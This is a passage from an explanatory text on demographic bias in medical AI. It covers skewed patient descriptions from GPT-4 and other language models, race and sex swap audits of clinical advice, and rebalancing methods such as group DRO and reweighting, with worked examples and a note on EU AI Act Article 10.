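The model would have passed an audit at Stanford, but it performed worse for both sexes after the move, especially for women. The rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The model and its training data, including the share of women, were the same in both tests.

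A developer with data from only one hospital can still improve the chance that a model will have small gaps between demographic groups at other hospitals. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and demographic attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. The gap at a new hospital remains unknown until someone measures it there, and as of 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test their models on outside data.

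## How language models describe and treat patients of different groups

Researchers test language models for bias between patient groups in two ways. In the first, they ask a model many times to invent a patient with a given disease, then count how often each group appears. This measures whom the model depicts, which is part of the second of the four claims. In the second, they give the model a fixed case, change only the patient's group and compare the advice. This is a medical version of the name-swap audit, so it bears on the third claim, about decisions.

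### Patients invented by GPT-4

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to write short patient descriptions like those used in medical teaching. For each of 18 diagnoses, they ran ten wordings of the request 100 times each, which produced 1,000 descriptions. For sarcoidosis, a disease that causes clumps of inflamed tissue, often in the lungs, GPT-4 described the patient as Black in 966 of 1,000 descriptions, and as a Black woman in 810.

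Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, so the question is how much higher. Suppose a group makes up 14% of a population and gets a disease at three times the rate of everyone else. Its share of the cases is

(0.14 × 3) / (0.14 × 3 + 0.86 × 1) = 0.42 / 1.28 ≈ 33%.

A model that assigns 95% of its cases to the group exaggerates a real difference, because 95% would be correct only if the group's rate were about 117 times everyone else's. The example is close to reality. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses US figures in which 33.2% of sarcoidosis patients are Black.

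GPT-4 exaggerated differences between the sexes too. When its descriptions stated the patient's sex, 97% of rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of multiple sclerosis patients were women, compared with about 74% and 76% in reality. It described mainly men with COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women at similar rates. Hispanic and Asian patients generally appeared too rarely, except in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B, where they appeared too often.

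Zack and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 1 and saw little change, so a low temperature does not explain the pattern. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group also made little difference. Asking it to avoid bias made it overrepresent women and Black patients across the diseases.

### Why a minority can appear too often

In most of the earlier examples of generated text and pictures, the less common group nearly disappeared, but here a minority of the population appears far too often. The same tendency to produce the typical case can cause both errors, because what is typical depends on the context, which in these requests is a disease.

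Huang and colleagues report figures by disease for seven older models with publicly available weights. Each model wrote 1,000 patient records for each of 20 diseases. The table shows the share of Black patients for three of the larger models.

| Disease | US patients | Llama 2 13B | Qwen-14B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | 33.2% | 53.9% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| HIV | 41.7% | 67.6% | 88.9% | 95.6% |
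| Pre-eclampsia | 18.0% | 54.6% | 53.3% | 69.1% |
| Hypertension | 14.7% | 71.8% | 49.7% | 77.2% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 25.0% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Multiple myeloma | 21.2% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.4% |

By these figures, Black people make up a larger share of patients with pneumonia or myeloma (a blood cancer) than of patients with hypertension. Yet when writing about hypertension, all three models described Black patients most of the time or very often, and they seldom did so for the other two diseases. The models' output therefore does not reflect the real proportions.

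Sharpening the real proportions, which means favouring the most common kind of patient, would not produce these results either. If a third of the sarcoidosis patients in the training text were Black, sharpening would make Black patients rarer. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power, for example, would reduce their share from 33% to about 6%. But if Black patients were 60% of the cases in which the text mentions race, the same calculation would increase their share to 84%. Medical authors may well mention race more often when they think it is relevant to the disease, just as captions more often state a mechanic's sex when she is a woman. This is a guess, because nobody has counted such mentions in these models' training text.

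The results for sex fit simple amplification better. Men are 52% of US patients with hypertension, but 94% to 97% of the hypertension patients these three models invented. Among the Qwen models, the share of men rose from 47% in the smallest to 93% and then 97% in the larger two. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models exaggerate more, though the trend was not statistically significant. There were exceptions, such as major depression, where women are 63% of US patients but Yi-34B wrote about more men than women.

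Results differ for other models and diseases. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* tested three chatbots and found no overrepresentation of Black or Hispanic patients in invented cancer cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared three Chinese models and found that Baichuan was more likely than the other two to underrepresent ethnic minorities in teaching cases.

### Reasoning models exaggerate too

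Newer models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which might reduce such errors. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, using two reasoning models released in January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They repeated the GPT-4 experiment with the same 18 conditions, but specified that the patients were in the United States. They recorded the patient's race and sex in each of the 36,000 descriptions, then subtracted each group's published share of US patients from its share of the invented patients.

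| Difference from published US figures | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients, median over 18 conditions | +44 points | +31 points |
| Black patients, lowest and highest | −12 to +75 | −21 to +81 |
| Hispanic patients, median | −14 | −8.8 |
| White patients, median | −8.2 | −21 |
| Women, median | −27 | −23 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for some race | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
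| Conditions with an error above 20 points for sex | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

For GPT-4, the median excess of Black patients had been 15 points, and errors for race exceeded 20 points in 12 of the 18 conditions. The excess was again clear in sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and hypertension. The models also exaggerated the share of whichever sex was more common among real patients. The median excess for women is negative because men are the majority of patients for most of the 18 conditions.

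Docking and colleagues read the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 20 of its patient descriptions. The model described a disease as "more prevalent in" a group and then chose a patient from that group, without citing any figures. This suggests another explanation for the sarcoidosis result. In the worked example, the group has the highest rate of the disease but only a third of the cases. A model that picks the group with the highest rate would write about that group every time, even if most patients belonged to other groups. Twenty descriptions are too few to show how often this happens, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

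The newer models were compared with earlier published results for GPT-4, which was not run again. The prompts also ask for one patient at a time, and a typical patient is a reasonable choice for a single teaching case. The harm comes from repetition, because students who see hundreds of such cases may overestimate the risk of sarcoidosis in Black women and fail to consider it in anyone else.

### When a patient's group should change the advice

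When two cases differ only in the patient's group, different advice is justified if the group changes the chance of a disease or the effect of a treatment, given everything else in the case, and if the advice changes no more than the evidence supports. For instance, pain in the lower abdomen has different possible causes in women and men, so a doctor should consider different diagnoses.

Suppose 2% of patients with a certain cough have a lung disease, but 6% of those from a high-risk group do. A scan shows a sign that is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of disease rises to 17% for most patients and 39% for those in the high-risk group. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the chance exceeds 25% would order one only for patients in the high-risk group, and would be right to do so. Group membership matters less as the other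 evidence gets stronger. If the sign were 1,000 times as common in people with the disease, the chances would be 95% and 98%, and patients in both groups would get a biopsy.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) used eight scenarios to check whether four commercial models gave advice based on false beliefs about racial groups. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* notes that earlier chatbots gave race-based answers to questions about lung capacity, skin thickness and kidney function.

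Real differences between groups can also mislead, because they may have social causes. *Sarcoidosis Epidemiology* (Hena, 2020), a review of research on the disease, reports that Black patients in the United States have more severe lung disease and higher mortality. Genes may contribute, but poorer access to care and bias among doctors probably do too. A model that treated the worse outcomes as purely biological could advise against treatment that would help.

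### GPT-4's advice on fixed cases

Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 19 expert-written teaching cases, chosen so that the list of likely diagnoses should be the same for every group. They changed the patient's race and sex and ran each version 25 times. In seven of the 19 cases, these changes significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis.

One case described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. In another case, a blood clot in the lung caused shortness of breath, and GPT-4 ranked panic disorder about one place higher for women than for men. This difference was less serious because the clot stayed at the top of the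 list and panic disorder was around eighth.

Across the 19 cases, GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI, 9% less often for Black patients than for white patients. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important in 71% of runs when the patient was a man and 58% when the patient was a woman. In an earlier study, cardiologists given the same case showed no significant difference between men and women for that test, but they were more likely to consider angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, highly valuable for men.

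Contrary to familiar stereotypes, in one case GPT-4's agreement that the patient was exaggerating pain was highest for a white man (3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5) and lowest for a Black woman (2.24). No group consistently got worse diagnoses across the cases. GPT-4 also did not consistently rank the correct disease higher for groups in which it is more common, so correct use of disease rates does not explain the differences between groups. These findings give reason to doubt that a model's exaggerated pictures of patients translate directly into its diagnoses.

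The two kinds of test can overlap, because a model may invent details while advising on a fixed case. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, GPT-3.5 wrote reports on 200 patients under different racial labels. Its restatement of the patient's history was biased in 16 reports, for example with an unfounded mention of a safari in South Africa for Black men. Race significantly affected the diagnosis in 21 reports.

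### A thousand emergency cases

The largest study of this kind appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a summary from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, the researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases. Half were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. The researchers repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details the same, and the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

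The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They were more likely to recommend CT and MRI scans for patients with high incomes, and more likely to recommend no further tests for patients with low incomes. The largest differences were in mental health assessments. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended these about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for other groups, and that clinical guidelines did not support the differences.

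*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested nine models using 500 synthetic cases and 23 patient labels. The gaps varied by type of decision. All nine models showed significant differences in recommending mental health assessments, and GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend one for a homeless patient than for a patient with no label. Only two models showed significant differences in deciding whether a case was urgent. Across all nine, the models were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to class Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients as urgent.

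Some of these differences could be partly justified. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a doctor might reasonably ask about it more often. But as with sarcoidosis, the size of the difference matters, and a patient with a broken wrist seldom needs a psychiatric assessment, whether or not they are homeless. Income is harder to defend as a reason for ordering a scan, because a low income can limit what a patient is able to pay for but does not make a CT scan less medically useful.

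The gaps in this study show that the models responded to the labels, but the direction of a gap does not by itself show which group fared worse, because more care is not always better. Faster treatment may help a Black patient, but an unnecessary invasive procedure exposes the patient to risk for no benefit.

### Dizziness and the opposite result

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), found gaps in the other direction. The researchers wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness, each in a neutral version and 33 versions with a patient label. Twelve models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version ten times, giving 2.04 million answers.

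| Patient label | Decision | Difference from the neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Black transgender woman | Mental health referral | −12.2 points |
| Black and homeless | Mental health referral | −9.1 points |
| Homeless | Mental health referral | −7.7 points |
| Low income | Brain imaging | +4.0 points |

In the larger study, homeless patients received more mental health recommendations than others, and patients with low incomes received fewer tests. The two studies used different models, cases and questions, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. A mental health referral for dizziness may be useful, because dizziness can have a psychological cause, but it can also mean that a doctor has dismissed a physical illness. Both studies suggest that a label can change the advice and that the direction of the change may depend on the complaint, as it depended on the occupation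 in hiring, but they don't support a general rule that language models send homeless patients to psychiatrists.

The differences were smaller when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information. Tessler and colleagues suggest that structured, detailed inputs could reduce bias. That seems sensible, but the finding does not prove that the differences were bias, because accurate probabilities for different groups would also converge as the evidence got stronger. The size of the gaps is better evidence of bias, since it is hard to think of a medical reason why being a Black transgender woman should make a patient with the same dizziness 12 points less likely to get a referral.

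### Nursing plans

Advice can also differ in what it includes. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a single scenario, in which a heart patient becomes upset and insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. The researchers used 96 combinations of patient age, sex, income, education and place of residence, but did not vary race. They recorded which of eight themes each plan covered.

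Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 33% more likely than those for middle-aged patients to cover pain and medication, and 62% more likely to cover family support. Plans for women were 10% less likely than those for men to cover safety management, and plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to suggest changes to the surroundings. Some of these differences may reflect good nursing, since an older patient may need more help from family, but leaving out a safety measure is harder to justify when the event is the same.

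Experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.47. Their ratings did not consistently favour better-off patients. Plans for low-income patients scored 0.33 points higher for completeness than those for middle-income patients. Plans for city dwellers scored 0.22 points higher for completeness than those for rural patients, but 0.09 points lower for safety. The paper describes lower safety for socially advantaged patients as a striking paradox, but its evidence is mainly this 0.09-point difference. Plans for men scored 0.34 points higher for safety than plans for women, a gap that is almost four times as large and favours the more advantaged group. The study used one scenario and one model, so these patterns may not apply to other kinds of care.

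### What each study compared the models with

Every gap in these studies is a difference from some reference, and the choice of reference affects what the gap means.

| Study | Reference | Main weakness of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zack and colleagues, invented patients; Docking and colleagues | Published shares of US patients | Counts only people whom doctors have diagnosed |
| Zack and colleagues, fixed cases | Other groups, and experts' diagnoses | Experts might expect different diagnoses for some groups |
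| Omar and colleagues; Tessler and colleagues | The same case with no label | The model may assume a group when none is stated |
| Nursing plans | Another group, and nurses' ratings | Ratings are subjective |

The published share of sarcoidosis patients who are Black depends on who gets diagnosed. If doctors look for sarcoidosis more readily in Black patients, they will miss more cases in other people, and the recorded share will be too high. Language models would then be exaggerating the true share even more than they appear to.

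Using an unlabelled case as the baseline can also mislead. Suppose a model recommends a mental health assessment for 20% of patients when their sexual orientation is not stated, and for 30% when it is, whether they are gay or straight. Both groups are 10 points above the baseline, but the model treats them alike. It is responding to the mention of sexual orientation, perhaps because doctors' notes usually mention it only when it seems relevant. This cannot explain all of the results from Omar and colleagues, since one small model recommended fewer assessments for patients labelled as Arab or Asian. Comparing labelled groups with each other as well as with the unlabelled case would separate the effect of having a label from the effect of belonging to a particular group.

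UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the *Nature Medicine* paper, reports that the differences in how the models treated patient groups did not match what doctors would recommend. This makes a medical justification less likely. But doctors can be biased too, as the cardiologists' ratings of angiography suggest, so a model could match their recommendations and still be biased.

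### Missing evidence on training text and patients

None of these studies counted how often patients of each group appear in a model's training text. The excess of Black patients in invented cases is evidence against the simplest version of the scarcity argument, that models rarely depict any group that is a minority in the population. The shortage of Hispanic patients fits that argument better, since it appeared in GPT-4, both reasoning models and all seven older models. But the studies treated "Hispanic" as an alternative to "white" or "Black", although a Hispanic person can also be white or Black. If medical texts describe many Hispanic patients only as white, a model could omit the word "Hispanic" even if it had learned from many such patients.

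Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies and named training data as a major source of bias. Four of the studies reported no significant bias. For most language models, researchers infer the role of training data from the model's output. A more direct test would be to take a model with public training text, count the sarcoidosis patients of each race described in that text, and compare those counts with the races of the sarcoidosis patients the model invents.

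The evidence on patients has a similar gap, because all of these experiments used written cases and none followed a patient whose doctor had received the advice. The review found no study that directly assessed bias in models after deployment. A doctor could reject a bad recommendation, but Zack and colleagues doubt that doctors would always recognise a biased one. A doctor who reads that a woman's stress test is of moderate importance does not see the answer the model would have given for a man.

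## Rebalancing the training data

The fourth claim is that a developer can remove a skew by rebalancing the training data. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers tested on stored data. Even a clear success in these tests shows only a smaller gap in a test set and doesn't establish that decisions about applicants or patients would be fairer.

### What each method minimises

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples. Let L_g(θ) be the average penalty for group g when the model's parameters are θ. If the group supplies n_g of the n examples, the overall average is

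Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g(θ),

so a group's share of the data is also its weight. Collecting more examples from a small group raises that weight, and it also makes L_g a better guide to people outside the dataset.

Cheaper methods change the weights without collecting anything. With k groups weighted equally, training minimises

(1/k) Σ_g L_g(θ).

Oversampling draws the small group's examples repeatedly. Undersampling discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Reweighting keeps every example and multiplies the penalty for an error on each one by a weight, which is larger for smaller groups.

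Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets no weights in advance. It minimises

max_g L_g(θ),

the penalty of whichever group is worst off. In practice, the training program keeps raising the weight of groups with a high penalty.

The hospital's drug program had to use a single dose for 900 patients who need 10 milligrams and 100 who need 20, and ordinary training set it at 11. Weighting the two groups equally means minimising ½(θ − 10)² + ½(θ − 20)², where θ is the dose, and gives 15. Rebalancing therefore moves error from the minority, whose error falls from 9 milligrams to 5, to the majority, whose error rises from 1 to 5. Group DRO, which minimises the error of the worst-served group, also gives 15, because any other dose is off by more than 5 milligrams for one group.

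The methods differ in how much information they keep, which matters once patients within a group vary. Here, as before, the standard deviation within a group is 6 milligrams. In the table, "effective records" means the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise answer. It equals (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each record's weight.

| Method | Number chosen | Effective records | Typical sampling error |
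|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11 | 1,000 | 0.19 |
| Undersampling to 100 and 100 | 15 | 200 | 0.42 |
| Oversampling or reweighting | 15 | 360 | 0.32 |
| Collecting 800 more minority records | 15 | 1,800 | 0.14 |

Group DRO and equal weights give different results when one group is harder to predict. Suppose the dose patients need has a standard deviation of 10 milligrams in the minority and 6 in the majority. The average penalties are (θ − 20)² + 100 and (θ − 10)² + 36, and Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two by choosing θ = 18.2. The program now gives the majority 8.2 milligrams too much on average, to compensate for variation among minority patients that no single dose could remove.

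### When rebalancing reduces error

If the program can fit a separate number for each group, the weights make no difference, because each number affects only its own group's penalty. Nine copies of the same 100 records have the same average as one copy, so the minority's sampling error stays at 0.6 milligrams until the hospital collects new records. A program that fits a single number for both groups still has an error of 5 under equal weights, and only the more flexible model, with a number for each group, removes it.

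Rebalancing can help more when a model relies on a shortcut. In the earlier example, 400 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women were ill, and the model classified every man as ill and every woman as healthy. The numbers of men and women were already equal, so balancing by sex would have changed nothing. If training instead gives equal weight to ill men, healthy men, ill women and healthy women, sex no longer predicts illness, and the model has to rely on the faint signs of disease in the scan.

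If diagnoses based on those signs are correct 85% of the time, the model misses 15 ill women and 60 ill men, compared with 100 women and no men before. Total errors, including false alarms, fall from 200 to 150. If the diagnoses are correct only 75% of the time, total errors rise to 250, because sex was a better predictor of illness for these patients. Even then, the underdiagnosis rate for women drops from 100% to 25%.

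None of these methods repairs biased labels, because extra weight on a mislabelled group is extra weight on the mistake.

### Simple balancing against complex methods

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares seven training methods on four datasets in which a model can use a shortcut. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. MultiNLI involves classifying how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are associated with contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and some comments mention a group such as women or Muslims.

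A "group" in these tests is a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men. The researchers tried 50 settings for each method on each collection and ran each setting five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for ordinary training and the three methods that balance groups.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
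| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Oversampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Undersampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO leads only because of its results on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, undersampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Undersampling was also seven times faster to train, because it discards so much data. On CelebA it kept only 5,548 images (3.4% of the total) and still beat ordinary training by six points.

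*Why Does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding 97% of the data can reduce error on the worst-performing group for one kind of linear classifier, when extreme examples are fairly common. The most extreme examples determine where this classifier sets its boundary, and a larger group supplies more of them.

The choice of which trained model to keep mattered more than the method. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the four methods in the table lost between 10 and 17 points, more than rebalancing had gained.

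### Eleven methods on medical images

The results for medical images were less encouraging. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten alternatives, including oversampling and group DRO. The comparison covered more than 7,000 models trained on ten public collections, which ranged from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. No alternative significantly beat ordinary training on overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-off group, or the gap in AUC between groups, either on the original collection or on images from a different source.

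This is weaker evidence against rebalancing than it first appears. The significance test compared average ranks, and with 11 methods and about 20 combinations of collection and patient attribute, a method has to rank roughly three places above ordinary training on average to pass. AUC also ignores the threshold, so it can miss a real fall in a group's underdiagnosis rate. The results are compatible with those of Idrissi and colleagues, who measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold, and balanced combinations of attribute and label, whereas the oversampling in MEDFAIR balanced groups of patients.

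Zong and colleagues suggest that the methods work less well than hoped because each targets one problem, while a real dataset may combine underrepresented groups, wrong labels and shortcuts. They also warn of "levelling down", in which a method closes the gap between groups by making predictions worse for the group that had more accurate ones. That may be defensible when a hospital is allocating a fixed number of intensive-care beds, but it is hard to defend in diagnosis, because missing one patient's tumour does not help anyone else.

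A simple change to model selection did help. Among trained models where no group could gain without another losing, choosing the one with the highest worst-group AUC significantly improved that measure compared with choosing by overall performance, and overall AUC did not fall significantly.

### Balancing the wrong groups

When a model performs worse for women, sex may not be the right attribute to balance. One chest X-ray model performed better for one sex, and balancing its training data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was treating chest drains and heart monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women.

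*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation in four image and text datasets. In the X-rays, the two groups were men and women, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of one group's training examples and 80% of the other's, but did not help predict the label in the test data. The table shows accuracy for the two groups, averaged over resampling and group DRO.

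| What training balanced | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two groups | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| Groups drawn at random | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Shortcut, label and group | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Balancing the data by sex helped men and women no more than balancing it by random groups, and it made overall performance worse in 10 of 16 experiments. But the data already had equal numbers of men and women, so balancing could not change the mix, and the small losses probably come from the balancing methods themselves. The results show that an accuracy gap between men and women is not enough reason by itself to balance by sex, but they don't show what happens when women are scarce in the data.

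### Fifteen Black participants

A test on heart scans comes closer to showing the effect of scarcity alone. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) trained a network to outline the chambers and muscle of the heart on MRI scans. They deliberately made the bias large by using training data from 4,221 white participants and only 15 Black ones. They scored the network on how well its outlines overlapped with an expert's, with 1 as a perfect score.

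| Method | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| Reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 |

Oversampling nearly closed the gap between Black and white participants, and scores for white participants barely fell. The network might have memorised the hearts of the 15 Black participants in the training data, since each appeared about 281 times as often as each white participant. But the scores come from 223 other Black participants.

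Reweighting has the same objective in theory, but it made matters worse, probably because training uses small batches. Most batches include none of the 15, so most training steps carry almost no weight and a few carry a great deal.

The success did not carry over to a London hospital, where the researchers tested 84 patients with suspected high blood pressure. Ordinary training already gave similar scores for white (0.886) and Black (0.879) patients, and oversampling slightly lowered both. Cropping the images to the heart did help; earlier work had traced the bias mainly to differences outside it. With cropping and oversampling together, the scores rose to 0.928 and 0.920.

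*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested rebalancing at an earlier stage, in the models that turn raw scanner data into images. The gains were modest and varied with the disease and the patient attribute. For sex, the better of two methods reduced the bias by a median of 16.5%. Reweighting reduced performance the least.

The newer comparisons are consistent with two of the older conclusions: simple methods can match complex ones, as oversampling matched group DRO on the heart scans, and no method works reliably across datasets and hospitals. They also help explain the inconsistency, because in both the X-ray and heart experiments, methods worked best when the researchers knew what was causing the gap between groups. A developer who finds worse results for one group should therefore look for the cause before changing the weights.

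### Equal counts and unequal outputs

Balanced data can still produce skewed output. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to label objects or activities in photographs of people. They then trained a second program to guess, from the labels alone, whether the photograph showed a man or a woman. The labels "leak" gender when these guesses beat chance. For comparison, the researchers added random mistakes to the correct labels until those labels were as inaccurate as the networks' labels.

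| Training data | Guesses right from the network's output | Guesses right from correct labels with random errors | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| Objects, balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| Activities, original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| Activities, balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

In the balanced sets, each label appeared about equally often with men and with women, yet the excess did not shrink. The researchers' explanation is that they could balance only what someone had labelled. For example, a balanced set might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, with children in many of the kitchens. If nobody labelled the children, the network can learn to associate children with cooking. Because children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the network will then predict cooking too often for women.

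Balancing helped somewhat, since the objects network leaked less in total. The excess may be overstated, because the second program received the network's detailed scores in one case and only yes-or-no labels, which carry less information, in the other. Leakage is also a different measure from bias amplification.

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper on how training shapes models, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask what share of training images should show women if a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in US labour statistics. They answer that matching the share in the training images to the target rate is insufficient, and that no current training method produces the desired rate.

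The two-outcome approximation for guidance shows how large the error can be. Suppose the target for chief executives is one-third women, the matching training images are one-third women, and the empty prompt produces men and women equally often. At a guidance setting of 4, the odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 16, and women appear in about 6% of the images. To reach one-third at that setting, the training odds would have to be (1/2)^(1/4), or 0.84, so about 46% of the training images would have to show women. If a user then lowered the guidance to 2, women would appear in 41% of the output. The correct training share therefore depends on the guidance setting, which the user may control.

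The mismatch between training data and output can be small. When Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts, the output of an early version of Stable Diffusion came within about a percentage point of the proportions in its training data, on average. But people rarely write prompts like captions, and developers who balance the training images cannot control which prompts people use.

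### The filter in DALL·E 2

Developers can also cause underrepresentation by accident. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI used automatic filters to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that a test model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women for the prompt "a ceo". The same model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

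The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI's possible explanations were that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often and that the filters were biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same reasons for a similar problem.

The change in the caption counts seems too small to explain the change in the pictures. If both words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. But the counts cover every kind of image, so the loss among pictures of executives may have been larger.

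OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting. Its own example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs and a filter that removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Cats then outnumber dogs two to one, and doubling the penalty on every dog photograph restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and gave each remaining image the weight

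P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The method needs no labels for gender or any other group. OpenAI kept the classifier weak so that it would pick up broad kinds of image instead of just learning the filter's rule.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values, and the test model's pictures moved much closer to those of the unfiltered model. This is good evidence that rebalancing can undo a known change to the data, but the reweighting was meant only to restore the original mix, in which "a ceo" already referred mostly to men. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company later tried to reduce that skew by intervening when a prompt described a person without stating race or gender, and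 did not change the training data.

### Missing labels and very small groups

Most rebalancing methods require a record of who belongs to which group, and many collections of résumés or scans have none. Idrissi and colleagues tested three methods that train without group labels. Ordinary training gave an average worst-group accuracy of 73.5%. Oversampling the rarer classes, such as blond hair, raised it to 76.2%, and retraining with extra copies of the examples that the first model got wrong raised it to 74.1%. Undersampling the more common classes lowered it to 69.6%. Both gains are small, and all three methods still used group labels to choose the final model.

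Inaccurate group labels are less of a problem than missing ones. Alloula and colleagues found that resampling and group DRO began to lose accuracy when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but still beat ordinary training.

Balancing across several attributes at once can produce very small groups. Two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and two diagnoses make 80 groups. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records and the smallest of these groups contains three patients. Undersampling every group to three patients would leave 240 records. Weighting the groups equally would make each patient in the smallest group count as much as 417 average patients, so any oddity in their scans would strongly influence the model. Alloula and colleagues found that splitting groups more finely did little harm, but they made their finer groups by halving larger ones, and none was nearly this small.

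### Representative data in EU law

Recording people's race or health to balance a dataset creates a privacy risk, and European data protection law restricts the use of such information. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) describes this as a clash between data protection and non-discrimination law. The EU's AI Act addresses both concerns.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The current text (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*) requires training and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also look for biases and gaps in the data and take steps to correct them. Representativeness is judged against the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used, but the Act sets no minimum share or count for any group.

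Meeting that standard would not guarantee equal accuracy, since a representative dataset can still include too few people from a rare group or contain a misleading correlation that a model can use as a shortcut. The separate duty to examine the data for bias may therefore help more than the requirement that the data be representative.

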